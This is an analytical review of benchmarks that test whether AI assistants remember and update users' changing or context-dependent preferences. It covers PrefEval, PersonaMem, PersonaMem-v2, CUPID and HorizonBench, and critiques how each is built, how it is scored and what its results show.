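The first part is plausible because the reminder sentence does roughly the same thing. It can also explain why a contradicting preference helped more than an unrelated one. Mentioning jazz twice makes it more prominent by the time New Orleans comes up, whether the user said they liked it or disliked it. Testing a neutral remark in the same place, such as "my neighbor plays jazz", would show how much of the gain comes from mentioning the subject alone.

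The evidence on attention is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues did not report attention for the contradiction experiment. When they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on PrefEval, it followed preferences better and its internal attention to them rose by up to 4.97%. But they saw no obvious difference in attention between explicit and implicit preferences, although models follow the implicit ones less often.

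A rise in adherence is not enough to conclude that the model adapts to change. Suppose the model acts on one of the two jazz statements in a share p of its responses, and follows the later one in a share r of those. Ignoring responses that satisfy the later preference by chance, its score is p × r. A model that acted on a preference 90% of the time and chose between the two at random would score 45%. If the score with a single preference was 10%, that would be a large improvement without any updating.

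A high baseline would rule out random choice. The related experiment used Claude 3 Sonnet with the reminder, a combination that averaged 86.8% at 70 turns and 54.9% at 300. If the contradiction experiment had a similar baseline, the model must have followed the later statement more often than not. It could still have done so for the wrong reason, as a comparison of three simple strategies shows:

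| Strategy | "I love jazz", then "I don't like jazz" | "I don't like jazz", then "I love jazz" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest statement | Avoids jazz | Includes jazz |
| Treat every dislike as permanent | Avoids jazz | Avoids jazz |
| Ignore preferences | Includes jazz | Includes jazz |

The experiment covers only the order in the middle column, where a model that always keeps a dislike gets full marks. Only the reverse order distinguishes that model from one that updates. Zhao and colleagues' explanation, that preferences accumulate as constraints, sounds more like keeping the dislike than updating.

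In the reverse order, where the user's latest statement is "I love jazz", a generic list of New Orleans attractions would satisfy that preference, so a model that ignores preferences would pass. To test this order, researchers would have to count how often the model still avoids jazz, or write new queries for which a generic response would violate the new preference.

The scoring rule is a separate limitation. The judge sees the original preference, the query and the response, but not the contradicting statement. Suppose a response notes that the user has said both things, recommends mostly other attractions and adds one jazz club in case the user is in the mood. It can pass because it acknowledges the dislike and explains the exception, but it scores no higher than a response that leaves out jazz without comment. A response that only asks which statement still holds fails as unhelpful. PrefEval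 also assumes that a relevant preference should guide the response. *PairPref* tests this assumption.

The experiment also does not penalize a memory system for discarding a preference that still holds in some contexts. A system that deleted "I love jazz" as soon as it stored "I don't like jazz" would not lose points, even if the user loves jazz at home and only avoids crowded clubs.

### Harder tests of forgetting

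Studies of plain recall give reason to doubt that contradictions generally help. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models information that changed over the course of the prompt. Every model had more trouble recalling the latest value than the first. PrefEval's order, in which the later statement is correct, should therefore be the harder one. The number of updates may explain why the results differ. The user in PrefEval contradicts themselves only once, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that recall of the latest value collapsed when there was a lot of interference.

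Telling a model to forget earlier values does not reliably make it use the latest one. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), such an instruction improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points after 100 updates. The models often gave a value from just before the instruction instead of the final one.

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 dialogues that test whether a model can disregard interfering information and keep what is useful. This is a broader task than following a reversed preference. Models did well without interfering information but struggled when it was present, and those with better memory were not better at disregarding it. A high score on PrefEval's main task, which mostly rewards remembering, may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a user who has changed their mind.

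## PersonaMem: tracking preferences that users say have changed

In PersonaMem, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, users tell the assistant that their preferences have changed and usually give a reason. In PrefEval's contradiction experiment, the user states a preference and later the opposite, without explanation. PersonaMem's questions cover the user's current preference, how it changed and why.

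### From a short persona to a million tokens

Jiang and colleagues began with 20 personas of one to three sentences each from the PersonaHub collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o expanded each into a fuller profile with about ten years of dated events, such as career moves. For each conversation topic, the model then listed 20 hobbies and randomly labeled ten as likes and ten as dislikes. The researchers instructed it to choose hobbies with enough general appeal that a dislike could later become a like. The model also wrote dated events for each topic, some of which change a preference, and gave the reason for each change.

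The template for these events records either a like or a dislike. A user can dislike cooking classes in one year and like them in the next, but the template has no field for liking them only with friends. The answer key therefore has one value for each preference at any date.

GPT-4o turned each stretch of the life history into a conversation of 15 to 30 turns, such as one in which the user seeks advice from an AI therapist. Its instructions were to include the reasons for any change and make the new attitude clear, without explicitly discussing the old event. The user therefore states the new preference, while the old one usually appears only in an earlier conversation. GPT-4o then made a second pass to look for events it had left out.

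Jiang and colleagues made more than 180 histories from the 20 personas by combining conversations in different orders, while keeping those on the same topic in sequence. Each history contains 10, 20 or 60 conversations, or about 32,000, 128,000 or 1 million tokens respectively. Generating the data cost about $2 per persona and topic, regardless of the history's length. During the test, the model also receives the user's name, age, gender, race and occupation.

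### The seven types of question

Each question is a new message from the user, with four possible replies. *Evoking User Memory* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of questions of each type in the three versions. The shares below combine those counts for all 5,990 questions.

| Type | Example from Jiang and colleagues | What the model needs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | The user once shared a playlist with friends and now asks for creative ways to share music. The reply suggests personalized playlists. | A past event | 7% |
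| New ideas | The user asks for a restaurant they haven't ordered from before. | Everything already mentioned | 22% |
| Latest preference | The user has switched from Italian to Mediterranean food and mentions an Italian meal. The reply brings up the switch. | The newest value | 28% |
| Full evolution | The user is thinking about a cooking class. The reply recalls an early dislike and a later interest. | The old and new values, in order | 12% |
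| Reasons for change | The user gave up Italian food because of a gluten allergy and mentions an Italian meal. The reply asks about the allergy. | The reason | 10% |
| Aligned recommendations | The user now prefers Mediterranean seafood and asks about lifestyle changes. The reply suggests a Mediterranean diet. | The newest value | 11% |
| New scenarios | The user likes a yoga class for its fixed weekly schedule and has no time to cook. The reply suggests weekly bento deliveries. | The reason, applied elsewhere | 9% |

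A profile that lists only current preferences, such as "prefers Mediterranean food," is enough to answer the questions on latest preferences and aligned recommendations, which make up 39% of the total. Questions about reasons and new scenarios require more information, but a memory system could store the reason with the newest preference and still discard the old one. Only the full-evolution questions, about one in eight, clearly require the system to remember a preference that has since changed.

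The mix of questions also depends on the length of the history. In the 32,000-token version, 24% of the questions ask about a preference's full evolution and only 3% (17 of 589) ask about the latest preference. In the 128,000-token version, the shares are 13% and 32%. Many researchers use the shortest version because it takes little compute, but it is a poor measure of whether a model uses the latest preference, since a single question changes that score by about six points.

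### Results from 2025

Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 128,000-token version. GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at about 52% each, while guessing would score 25%. Models that reason before answering, such as o1 with 50%, had no advantage. All of these models are now out of date.

The models averaged 74% accuracy when the relevant preference came up in the most recent conversation and 35% when it was ten conversations back. Accuracy partly recovered for information near the start of the history, a pattern researchers also see when models process other long texts.

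The models did much better at recounting a change than at acting on it. They averaged 72% on the reasons for a change and 62% on its full course, but only 43% on the latest preference and on recommendations that fit it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going over every update prompts the model to reason about the changes.

The tasks also differ in the number of steps. A reply that recounts a change names the preference and describes its history, so the model can check each claim against the conversations. A recommendation may not mention the preference at all, so the model has to work out that a liking for Mediterranean seafood is relevant to a question about lifestyle, check whether the user still likes it, and then judge four suggestions that all sound reasonable.

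Both explanations assume that the models used the history to answer. Zhang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because they also tested a model without any history:

| Question type, 128,000-token version | Average of 15 models (Jiang and colleagues) | No history (Zhang and colleagues) | Retrieved history (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for change | 72% | 67.7% | 80.3% |
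| Full evolution | 62% | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| Shared facts | 46% | 22.8% | 62.6% |
| Latest preference | 43% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
| Aligned recommendations | 43% | 27.5% | 53.6% |
| New scenarios | 36% | 19.2% | 41.3% |
| New ideas | 18% | 17.4% | 32.6% |

The model picked the right account of how a preference had evolved almost two-thirds of the time without seeing any conversations. Retrieved history raised its score by only about 4 points on these questions, compared with 33 on questions about the latest preference and 40 on questions about shared facts. Recounting a change therefore looked easy in 2025 largely because many of the questions give away the answer. In the cooking-class example, someone who is thinking of signing up probably likes the idea by now, so a model can rule out any account that ends in dislike.

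The history does help with questions about why a preference changed when it is short enough. In the 32,000-token version, the model's score on those questions rose from 73% with no history to 94% with the full history. Its score on questions about the full evolution of a preference rose from 63% to 72%.

Jiang and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem by removing every question that a model could answer without context. The filter evidently left many such questions in the two types about change. In some other types, removing the questions that a model guessed correctly may have left those that models tend to guess wrong. A model without any history can then score below 25%, as it does on new ideas. The 15 models' average of 18% on new ideas is therefore weak evidence that the history misled them.

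*TransMem* (2026) describes another attempt to clean the data. Its researchers had GPT-4o look for questions whose wording alone identifies the right option, and removed 114 of the 589 questions in the shortest version. Even so, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from February 2026, answered 67% of the remaining questions about reasons and 57% of those about evolution without seeing any history.

Questions can be written so that they don't give away the answer. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a separate benchmark, the user asks questions such as "What multi-course dining style do I enjoy?", and every model scored below 3% without the conversations. Part of the difference comes from the format, since those models had to supply an answer rather than choose one from a list.

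### Retrieval and memory systems

Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with two kinds of external memory on the 32,000-token histories. One was a search tool that retrieved the five messages most similar to the question. The other was Mem0, which retrieved five of its stored facts. Both improved accuracy, especially on questions about facts the user had shared and about new scenarios. The search tool did better than Mem0 on most types of question.

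Original messages may contain the reason for a change and the user's own wording, which extracted facts can omit. At the time, Mem0 also deleted contradicted facts, which would hurt its performance on questions about how preferences evolved, but the experiment did not test this effect separately. Later results are less clear. In *TransMem*'s tests on 128,000-token histories, Mem0 scored two points higher than plain search with Qwen3.5-27B, and the two methods tied with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

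TransMem is a memory system designed for changing preferences. It stores ordinary facts along with a record of each change, which includes the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date the new one takes effect. To answer a question, it retrieves relevant facts, then follows links from them to related changes. With Qwen3.5-27B, it had the best overall scores of the memory systems compared, at 69% on the short histories and 65% on the 128,000-token ones.

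On the longer histories, TransMem, which keeps such records, improved scores less on questions about full evolution than on questions about the latest preference. It scored 62.3% on full evolution, compared with 58.6% for the same model with no history. On the latest preference, it raised the score from 38.9% to 69.2%, though two systems without such records did slightly better. The small gain on evolution may be due more to questions that give away their answers than to weak records. PersonaMem currently gives memory developers little reason to keep a user's old preferences, even though it has a question type for them.

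An overall score can also hide differences between methods. *ProTTT* (2026) trains a model to retain general knowledge about a user more than a detailed record of past conversations. This helps most with recommendations and new scenarios, and less consistently with questions that require recalling precise details, such as the order in which preferences changed.

### The answer key and the Italian meal

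To check the data, Jiang and colleagues had three annotators from their own institutions review 90 questions. The annotators saw the conversation behind each question and knew which reply was marked as correct. By majority vote, they judged 97.8% of the questions appropriate, 95.6% relevant to the user, and 97.8% of the marked replies correct. They judged the marked reply better than all three alternatives in 90% of cases, but agreed with each other much less on this than on the other judgments.

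These are good results, but all 90 questions came from a single persona, so that the annotators had to learn only one life history. The annotators also already knew the intended answers, so the check shows that the answer key is usually defensible, but not how often people would have chosen the same answers themselves. It also did not test whether the questions could be answered without the history.

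In the paper's example of a latest-preference question, the expected reply is debatable. A user who was a big fan of Italian food says, "I prefer Mediterranean cuisine now," and later mentions going to an Italian restaurant the day before. The reply marked correct is "Nice to hear! Though I thought you prefer Mediterranean food now."

This reply shows that the model remembers the newest preference, but it also implies that one dinner is inconsistent with that preference. A user who prefers one cuisine can still eat another. A friend may have chosen the restaurant, the user may still enjoy Italian food now and then, or the user's preference may be changing back. "How was it?" would suit all of these cases, but it contains no evidence of memory, so it would earn no credit on a test that scores replies for such evidence.

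The example for reasons uses the same restaurant visit more effectively. This user stopped eating Italian food because of a gluten allergy, and in the reply marked correct, the assistant asks about the allergy and guesses that the restaurant had gluten-free pizza. The memory helps explain how the meal fits with what the user said before. Remembering the allergy is also practical, since the wrong pizza could make the user ill.

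The Mediterranean example therefore tests both whether the model can recall the preference and whether it brings it up. *RealCompanion* (2026) criticizes memory benchmarks in general on these grounds. When researchers write a question that calls for a stored fact, they have already decided that the assistant should look it up, and the score combines finding the fact with using it well.

The reply marked correct also encourages the assistant to slightly oversimplify the user's tastes. If the profile says "Mediterranean", the assistant points out the Italian meal as an oddity, though it could be evidence that the user likes both. Under the rule in *PersonaMem-v3*, which discounts a single contradiction, the profile would stay the same and the assistant would have no reason to comment.

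It is unclear how many of the 1,651 latest-preference questions resemble this example. In the instructions that Jiang and colleagues print for generating them, the user instead asks for a recommendation and the assistant gives one that fits the newest preference. The instructions printed for new ideas are identical, so one of the two may be a mistake. If the printed instructions for latest-preference questions are correct, most of these questions test whether the model can use the latest preference, and few require it to comment on an inconsistency.

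### What a wrong answer reveals

Jiang and colleagues write that PersonaMem's wrong answer options contain outdated or irrelevant information about the user. But Li and colleagues, who built HorizonBench, mark PersonaMem in a table comparing benchmarks as not offering the user's previous preference as an option.

The two descriptions may not conflict, because Li and colleagues set a stricter standard. Their own wrong option for a changed preference is labeled and matches the old value exactly. A wrong option in PersonaMem could use outdated information more loosely, for example by suggesting an activity from an earlier period of the user's life. Elsewhere in their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the wrong options more broadly, as reasonable replies that overlook or contradict the user's persona. They print instructions for the questions and the correct replies, but not for the wrong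 options. Some questions may therefore include the old preference, but Jiang and colleagues do not show that every question about a change does.

Jiang and colleagues report only how often models were right. A model that answers a food question incorrectly may have gone back to the user's old taste, confused two topics or picked the most generic suggestion, and all three errors are scored the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 9% on the latest preference, far below chance. It could have chosen outdated preferences most of the time, but this can't be confirmed from the published scores. Distinguishing a forgotten preference from a failure to update requires a record of which wrong option the model chose.

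PersonaMem also has a second scoring method, which does not let the model compare the options. It calculates how likely the model would be to write each reply r, given the conversation history C and the question q, and averages over the reply's T tokens:

score(r) = (1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | C, q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the reply with the highest score counts as the model's answer. On the short histories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% with this method and 41% on ordinary multiple choice. The method is closer to real use, since an assistant has no list of replies to choose from, but it requires probabilities that most commercial models do not provide. It could also measure how strongly a model favors an old preference over a new one if the options were labeled.

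### PersonaMem-v2: preferences the user only implies

Users usually reveal their preferences to a chatbot indirectly, for example by asking it to polish an email that mentions where they like to eat. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), released in December, is a second benchmark built around such hints. It has 1,000 personas, more than 20,000 preferences and 5,000 test questions, with histories of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 generated and checked the data, and only about 30% of the questions passed every check. One check removed questions that a model could answer without the history, and another removed those in which a wrong option also matched the user's preference.

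Some of the preferences fit a stereotype of the persona, some go against it and others are neutral. To sort them, the researchers had the model guess from each preference alone what kind of person held it. They labeled the preference stereotypical if the guess resembled the real persona and anti-stereotypical if it was close to the opposite. A model that relies on assumptions about, say, age or nationality will do well on stereotypical preferences and badly on anti-stereotypical ones.

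The researchers tested six OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-5-Chat, and the scores ranged from about 37% to 48%. These averages cover all the models and both history lengths, and the ± figures show how much the results varied:

| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9 ± 5.7% |
| Neutral | 41.6 ± 3.3% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0 ± 5.0% |
| Unchanged | 40.1 ± 2.7% |
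| Changed | 35.4 ± 10.5% |
| The user's own | 42.1 ± 4.9% |
| Someone else's, mentioned by the user | 17.5 ± 11.7% |

The 16-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences suggests that the models filled in missing information with assumptions about people like the user. They also often mistook another person's preference for the user's, for example when the user pasted in a message someone else had written. A profile can therefore be wrong even if the user's preferences have never changed or conflicted.

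The evidence that models handle changed preferences worse is weaker. Accuracy was about five points lower for these preferences, but the results varied so much that the difference may not be reliable. Removing irrelevant conversations to shorten the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens did not help significantly, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have difficulty interpreting hints rather than finding them.

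The second version handles change differently from the first. It places each update after the original preference in the history, and some users ask the assistant to forget something they said. However, it has no separate question types for how or why a preference changed. Each question tests a single preference, and the correct reply is the one that suits the user now. An assistant could in principle answer all of them from a profile that stores one current value for each preference.

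The paper's example of a change shows how keeping only the latest preference could erase an earlier one that still holds. A user is interested in vegetarian recipes and later, after starting a fitness routine, asks for high-protein meals. If the second preference replaces the first, the assistant might suggest grilled chicken. But the user may now want meals that are both vegetarian and high in protein, such as lentils or tofu.

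Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to maintain a written memory of each user. The model reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk it rewrites the memory, which can be no longer than 2,048 tokens:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here Cᵢ is the new chunk, Mᵢ₋₁ is the previous memory and f is the language model. The model answers the question from the final memory alone. It scored 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on free responses. GPT-5-Chat, which had the full history but no training on the task, scored 45.6% and 46.2%. The same small model, when trained to read the full history, scored 53.8% and 56.0%.

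A short memory can still record a preference together with its conditions. One stored profile notes that a user likes outdoor activities in spring but avoids grassy areas because of a pollen allergy. However, training rewards the model only for its final answer, so if no question is about what the user used to prefer, the model learns to discard old preferences to save space. Little is lost for the pizza lover with a gluten allergy, but an assistant would need the old preference if the user might return to it.

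The format of the training questions also mattered. Training the full-history model only on multiple-choice questions lowered its free-response performance by 13.1% compared with training on a mix of both formats, so choosing a reply that suits a user is evidently a somewhat different skill from writing one.

*EvoArena* (2026) adds PersonaMem-Evo, a set of 505 questions about ten personas. Many of them require more than one stored preference, and the conflict-resolution questions require two. A model that retrieves only the entry closest to the request would miss half of the evidence for a conflict-resolution question, even if that entry were up to date.

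## CUPID: opposite preferences in different contexts

CUPID, presented at the same 2025 conference as PersonaMem, ties each preference to a particular person, place, tool or activity in the user's life. A user can hold opposite preferences in two of these contexts at the same time. PersonaMem has no way to record a preference that applies only around certain people.

### Context factors and contextual preferences

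The researcher from the first section wants classical methods in drafts with Dr. Chen and computational methods in drafts with Dr. Park. Each collaborator is a context factor, which Kim and colleagues define as an element of the user's world that influences a conversation. The contextual preference is the value, requirement or constraint that the user holds whenever that factor is involved. Most of these preferences concern how the assistant should do a task, and they are more elaborate than a simple dislike such as "I don't like jazz."

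Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 252 personas with eight context factors each. For every factor, it first invented a backstory to explain the preference. The last two factors are of the same kind but have incompatible preferences. One persona, a chemistry teacher, wants slides for his regular class to rely on pictures and animations, but slides for his advanced class to rely on written explanations, with small diagrams in the corners.

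The backstories are meant to stop a model from guessing the preference from the name of the factor, but they do not always succeed. For example, a cartographer wants formal, numbered sections for an environmental agency and informal bullet points for a technology hub, which a model might well guess without any history. Kim and colleagues did not report scores without history, so it is unclear how much guessing contributes to the results. Testing models without history on PersonaMem showed that they could answer many of its questions from the questions alone.

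### Revealing a preference through feedback

The user in CUPID opens each conversation with a request that names the context factor but leaves out the preference. GPT-4o plays the user and has a checklist of what the preference requires. Llama 3.1 8B plays the assistant. After each response, the simulated user:

1. checks the response against every item on the list and scores it from 1 to 10;
2. chooses what to mention, including at most one item that the response failed;
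3. writes a short message that hints at those items without stating them.

When a response scores 10, the user ends the conversation with a message that alludes to any items not yet mentioned, so that the whole preference has come up at least once. Kim and colleagues chose a weak assistant because its mistakes give the user more chances to give feedback.

Some of the hints state much of the preference outright. In one dialogue, a mathematician asks for help with a proof that Dr. Chen will review. The assistant's revision still relies on computer simulations, so the mathematician asks for a version without simulations or geometric intuition. The model under test still has to link this feedback to work for Dr. Chen.

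Each test case, or instance, has eight earlier conversations and a new request. The conversations total about 8,200 tokens, a quarter of PersonaMem's shortest histories. There are 252 instances of each of three types. If the new request concerns a draft with Dr. Chen, they look like this:

| Type | Earlier conversations about Dr. Chen | About Dr. Park | About other factors | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
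| Consistent | 2, classical methods | 0 | 6 | Classical |
| Contrastive | 2, classical methods | 2, computational methods | 4 | Classical |
| Changing | 2, classical methods, then 2, computational methods | 0 | 4 | Computational |

In the changing instances, the user does not announce that anything has changed. The later feedback simply points the other way.

Two annotators checked the data by reading messages that GPT-4o had picked out as possible evidence for each preference and confirming that the new request did not reveal the preference. Kim and colleagues then rewrote parts of about 9% of the instances. The annotators rated the requests 4.08 out of 5 for realism. This check shows the evidence is present in the history, but no one measured how often a person who read all eight conversations would infer the right preference.

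### The checklist metric

CUPID scores two tasks separately. In the inference task, the model describes the user's likely preference in one sentence of at most 30 words. GPT-4o breaks this description and the true preference into separate checklists, then compares each item with the other preference. An item scores 1 if the other preference fully covers it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 otherwise.

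Let p be the true preference and Q its checklist, and let p̂ be the inferred preference and Q̂ its checklist. Then:

Precision = (1/|Q̂|) Σ match(q̂, p), summed over the items q̂ in Q̂

Recall = (1/|Q|) Σ match(q, p̂), summed over the items q in Q

Recall (R) measures how much of the true preference the model found, and precision (P) measures how much of the model's answer matches the true preference. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

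Suppose the researcher wants drafts for Dr. Chen to use classical methods, prove every claim in full and avoid appeals to diagrams. The model infers a preference for classical methods, rigorous proofs, a formal tone and a short summary. Classical methods match fully, rigorous proofs partly match full proofs, and the model's answer doesn't mention diagrams, so recall is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%. The tone and the summary match nothing in the true preference, so precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 37.5%. F1 is about 43%.

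The researcher may like a formal tone, but inferring that preference still counts as an error in the precision score, because the answer key contains only the preference that the program assigned to Dr. Chen.

The metric can also favor an answer that nobody could act on. A model that cannot tell which collaborator matters could list both preferences, with three items each. If the matcher credits each item separately, this answer gets 100% recall, 50% precision and 67% F1, while choosing one collaborator at random would average 50% on all three. The 30-word limit leaves little room for listing both, and the model is told that wrong details will lower its score, but precision is still worth reading separately from F1.

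GPT-4o's matches agreed fairly well with the majority vote of human annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.769. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.) The annotators agreed less with each other, at 0.467, so deciding whether an item is partly covered is somewhat subjective. A cheaper matcher from the research group behind CUPID, kixlab's *prefmatcher-7b*, reached 0.748. It was trained on about 4,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, so it probably shares some of GPT-4o's tendencies. The two matchers give almost identical average scores for each model.

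In the generation task, the model responds to the request, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10 how well the response satisfies the true preference. The judge sees the checklist and is instructed to ignore everything else. A proof in the right style could therefore score highly even if it were wrong.

### Results from 2025

Kim and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, all now out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on both measures, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. Every model had higher recall than precision, meaning that the irrelevant material in the answers outweighed the relevant material they left out.

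The table gives F1 scores for five of the models and the average for all ten. The last column gives the results when the models received only the earlier conversations that shared the preference behind the new request.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
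| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| Average of ten models | 42.1 | 39.9 | 47.4 | 66.6 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations raised F1 by 18 to 30 points, so choosing the right part of the history was a large part of the problem. But models still made errors without conversations from other contexts in their history, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a precision of just under 70%.

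Kim and colleagues read 50 poor answers from each of two models and found that the models went wrong in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 took a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its poor answers, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40%. In half of its poor answers, Llama did not really use the history and instead offered something that the request mentioned or that common sense would suggest. An assistant that uses the wrong context might give Dr. Chen a draft full of simulations, while one that doesn't really use the history would give anyone the same competent draft.

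Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead could have come from familiarity with the data, since a closely related model wrote most of it. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each generate new instances for 64 of the personas. They then tested these two models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both new sets and on the original instances for the same personas. The three models ranked in the same order on all three sets.

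In the generation task, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 7.68 out of 10, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 7.16. When the researchers gave the models the user's preference, nine of the ten scored above 8.6, so the models could write a suitable response once they had that information.

Across the ten models, average inference and generation scores had a correlation of 0.764. Kim and colleagues suggest running only the inference task, which is cheaper. That seems reasonable for a rough ranking, but the correlation leaves about two-fifths of the variation between models unexplained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth on inference and eighth on generation, while o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, ranked seventh on inference and third on generation. The correlation also compares average scores across models, so it does not show that a model that correctly infers a particular preference will then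 satisfy it.

### Is contrast or change harder?

The published scores suggest that contrastive instances are harder than changing ones. Nine of the ten models had a lower F1 on contrastive instances, and all ten had a lower generation score, with an average of 5.63 compared with 7.33 on changing instances. Kim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They found that models did better when the relevant conversations came near the end of the history, where they tend to be in changing instances.

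The way the data is built makes this difference large. For each persona, the program places four conversations about the main factor at random positions in a sequence of twelve. The first two express the original preference and the last two express the changed one. The program then removes four of the twelve conversations to make each type of instance, leaving eight. If the placement is random as described, the two relevant conversations have an average position of about 3.3 out of eight in consistent and contrastive instances, and about 6.3 in changing ones.

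By the same arithmetic, the latest conversation with either collaborator would be with Dr. Park in about four-fifths of contrastive instances, although the request is about Dr. Chen. A model that applied the newest-value rule regardless of collaborator would therefore usually be wrong in contrastive instances, but always right when the preference had changed.

The two models with the best inference scores show less of this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.4 points lower on contrast and 4.5 lower on change than on consistent instances, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.5 and 4.1 lower. Both kinds of conflict were about equally hard for these models, even with the newer preference in a favorable position. A fair comparison would keep the relevant conversations in the same positions in every instance type. It would also match the preferences, because changing instances are scored against the new preference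 and the other types against the original one. The new preferences may happen to be easier to satisfy, which would explain some of the generation gap.

Conflicting preferences account for little of the models' difficulty on CUPID. Adding two conversations with the opposite preference lowered the average F1 only from 42.1 to 39.9. The models already scored low on the consistent instances, where they had to find two useful conversations among eight and infer a detailed preference from hints. A low overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model confuses opposite preferences, and the contrastive score is most informative when compared with the consistent score.

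### Replacing conversations with summaries

Kim and colleagues imitated a memory system by having each model summarize every earlier conversation under two headings, the context and the preference. The model then did both tasks from its own summaries.

Weaker models gained the most from summaries. Mistral 7B's F1 rose from 28.6 to 41.8, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 55.8 to 53.3 and DeepSeek-R1's from 49.3 to 48.0. The researchers conclude that summaries help weaker models extract preferences but deprive stronger ones of some information. In generation, however, nine of the ten models scored at least slightly higher with summaries, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 7.16 to 7.57.

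Summaries also reduced the lead of changing instances over contrastive ones in average F1 from 7.6 points to 3.5. Scores rose by about four points on consistent and contrastive instances but stayed level on changing ones. This may be because an early conversation is easier to find when it takes up a few lines under a clear heading.

This experiment tests summaries under favorable conditions. Each conversation has its own note that names its context, so Dr. Chen's preference and Dr. Park's stay separate. A memory system that merges everything about the researcher's drafts into one entry could lose that distinction before the model receives the request, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

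### Newer models and simpler contexts

Nobody seems to have published CUPID scores for the models of 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Why Bother Me Again?* (October 2026), a benchmark of how users want an assistant to interact with them at work and in private, such as how often it should contact them unprompted. Its tests included GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer model than any in the CUPID paper. With every memory system, the assistant still applied some preferences from one context to the other.

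Three of the four memory systems, including Mem0, were no better at selecting the user's preference than an assistant with no memory. In one case, all four had stored a user's objection to unprompted contact at work, but only the one that kept its notes in files showed the objection to the assistant. CUPID's models had improved sharply when they didn't have to find the right conversations themselves, and finding the right record was evidently still a problem in 2026.

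CUPID makes that search simpler than it would often be in practice. Kim and colleagues assume that a single factor governs each conversation. The researcher never writes a paper with both Dr. Chen and Dr. Park, where the two preferences would conflict and the assistant couldn't simply follow one of them. The preference attached to the named factor also always applies, whereas BenchPreS and *PairPref* include situations where the assistant should ignore a stored preference.

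The request always names the factor, so every instance has one right answer. A response that only asked which collaborator the draft is for would satisfy none of the checklist items, though it could be the best response to a request that didn't include the name, like those in TANGLE.

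## HorizonBench: preference changes the user never states

One user in HorizonBench used to like Socratic discussion, in which the assistant replies with questions that make her think. She has since become a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks, but she has told the assistant only about the new job, not the new preference. Later she asks whether being respected matters more than being liked. If the assistant replies with more questions, it has recalled her earlier preference, but HorizonBench scores the reply as wrong.

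In HorizonBench, a life event may be the only clue that a user's preference has changed, whereas PersonaMem's users announce such changes and CUPID's users reveal them through feedback. Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to distinguish forgetting what a user said from failing to update it. The figures below come from the November 19, 2026 version.

### From a life event to a question

The generator builds each history and its questions in five steps:

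1. It gives each user a profile and a network of linked preferences. A link might run from diet to choice of restaurant, and from there to plans for going out.
2. Life events happen over six simulated months. Each has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a setting based on a 13-week study of real people.
3. When an event does change preferences, the program selects two to five linked ones. A language model then invents a single event that would change them all, with a clearly different new value and a reason for each.
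4. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new values. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes reveal them.
5. Once a preference has gone unexpressed for 30 days, the program can write a conversation in which the assistant's next reply depends on it. That reply becomes a question with five options.

Each option matches a different value of the same preference. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong options matches the old value.

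In the paper's full example, Mei Ling Chen runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she responds well to stories and imagery. Her restaurant then has a fire and later wins a heritage award, and by November the program has changed her preferred kind of support to a step-by-step plan. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The options are a story, a three-step plan, some reflective questions, a list of quick tips and a sympathetic message. All five would suit the moment, so the choice is meant to depend on her history. The plan is correct, and the story matches her old preference.

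Many of the preferences concern how the assistant should talk, because about three-quarters of the generated conversations involve emotional support, storytelling or romance. The histories average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens.

### Why models can score below the guessing rate

Three language models generated 45,006 candidate questions. To remove those that a model could answer without knowing the user, Li and colleagues gave each question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered incorrectly. This left 4,245 questions (9.4%) from 360 users' histories.

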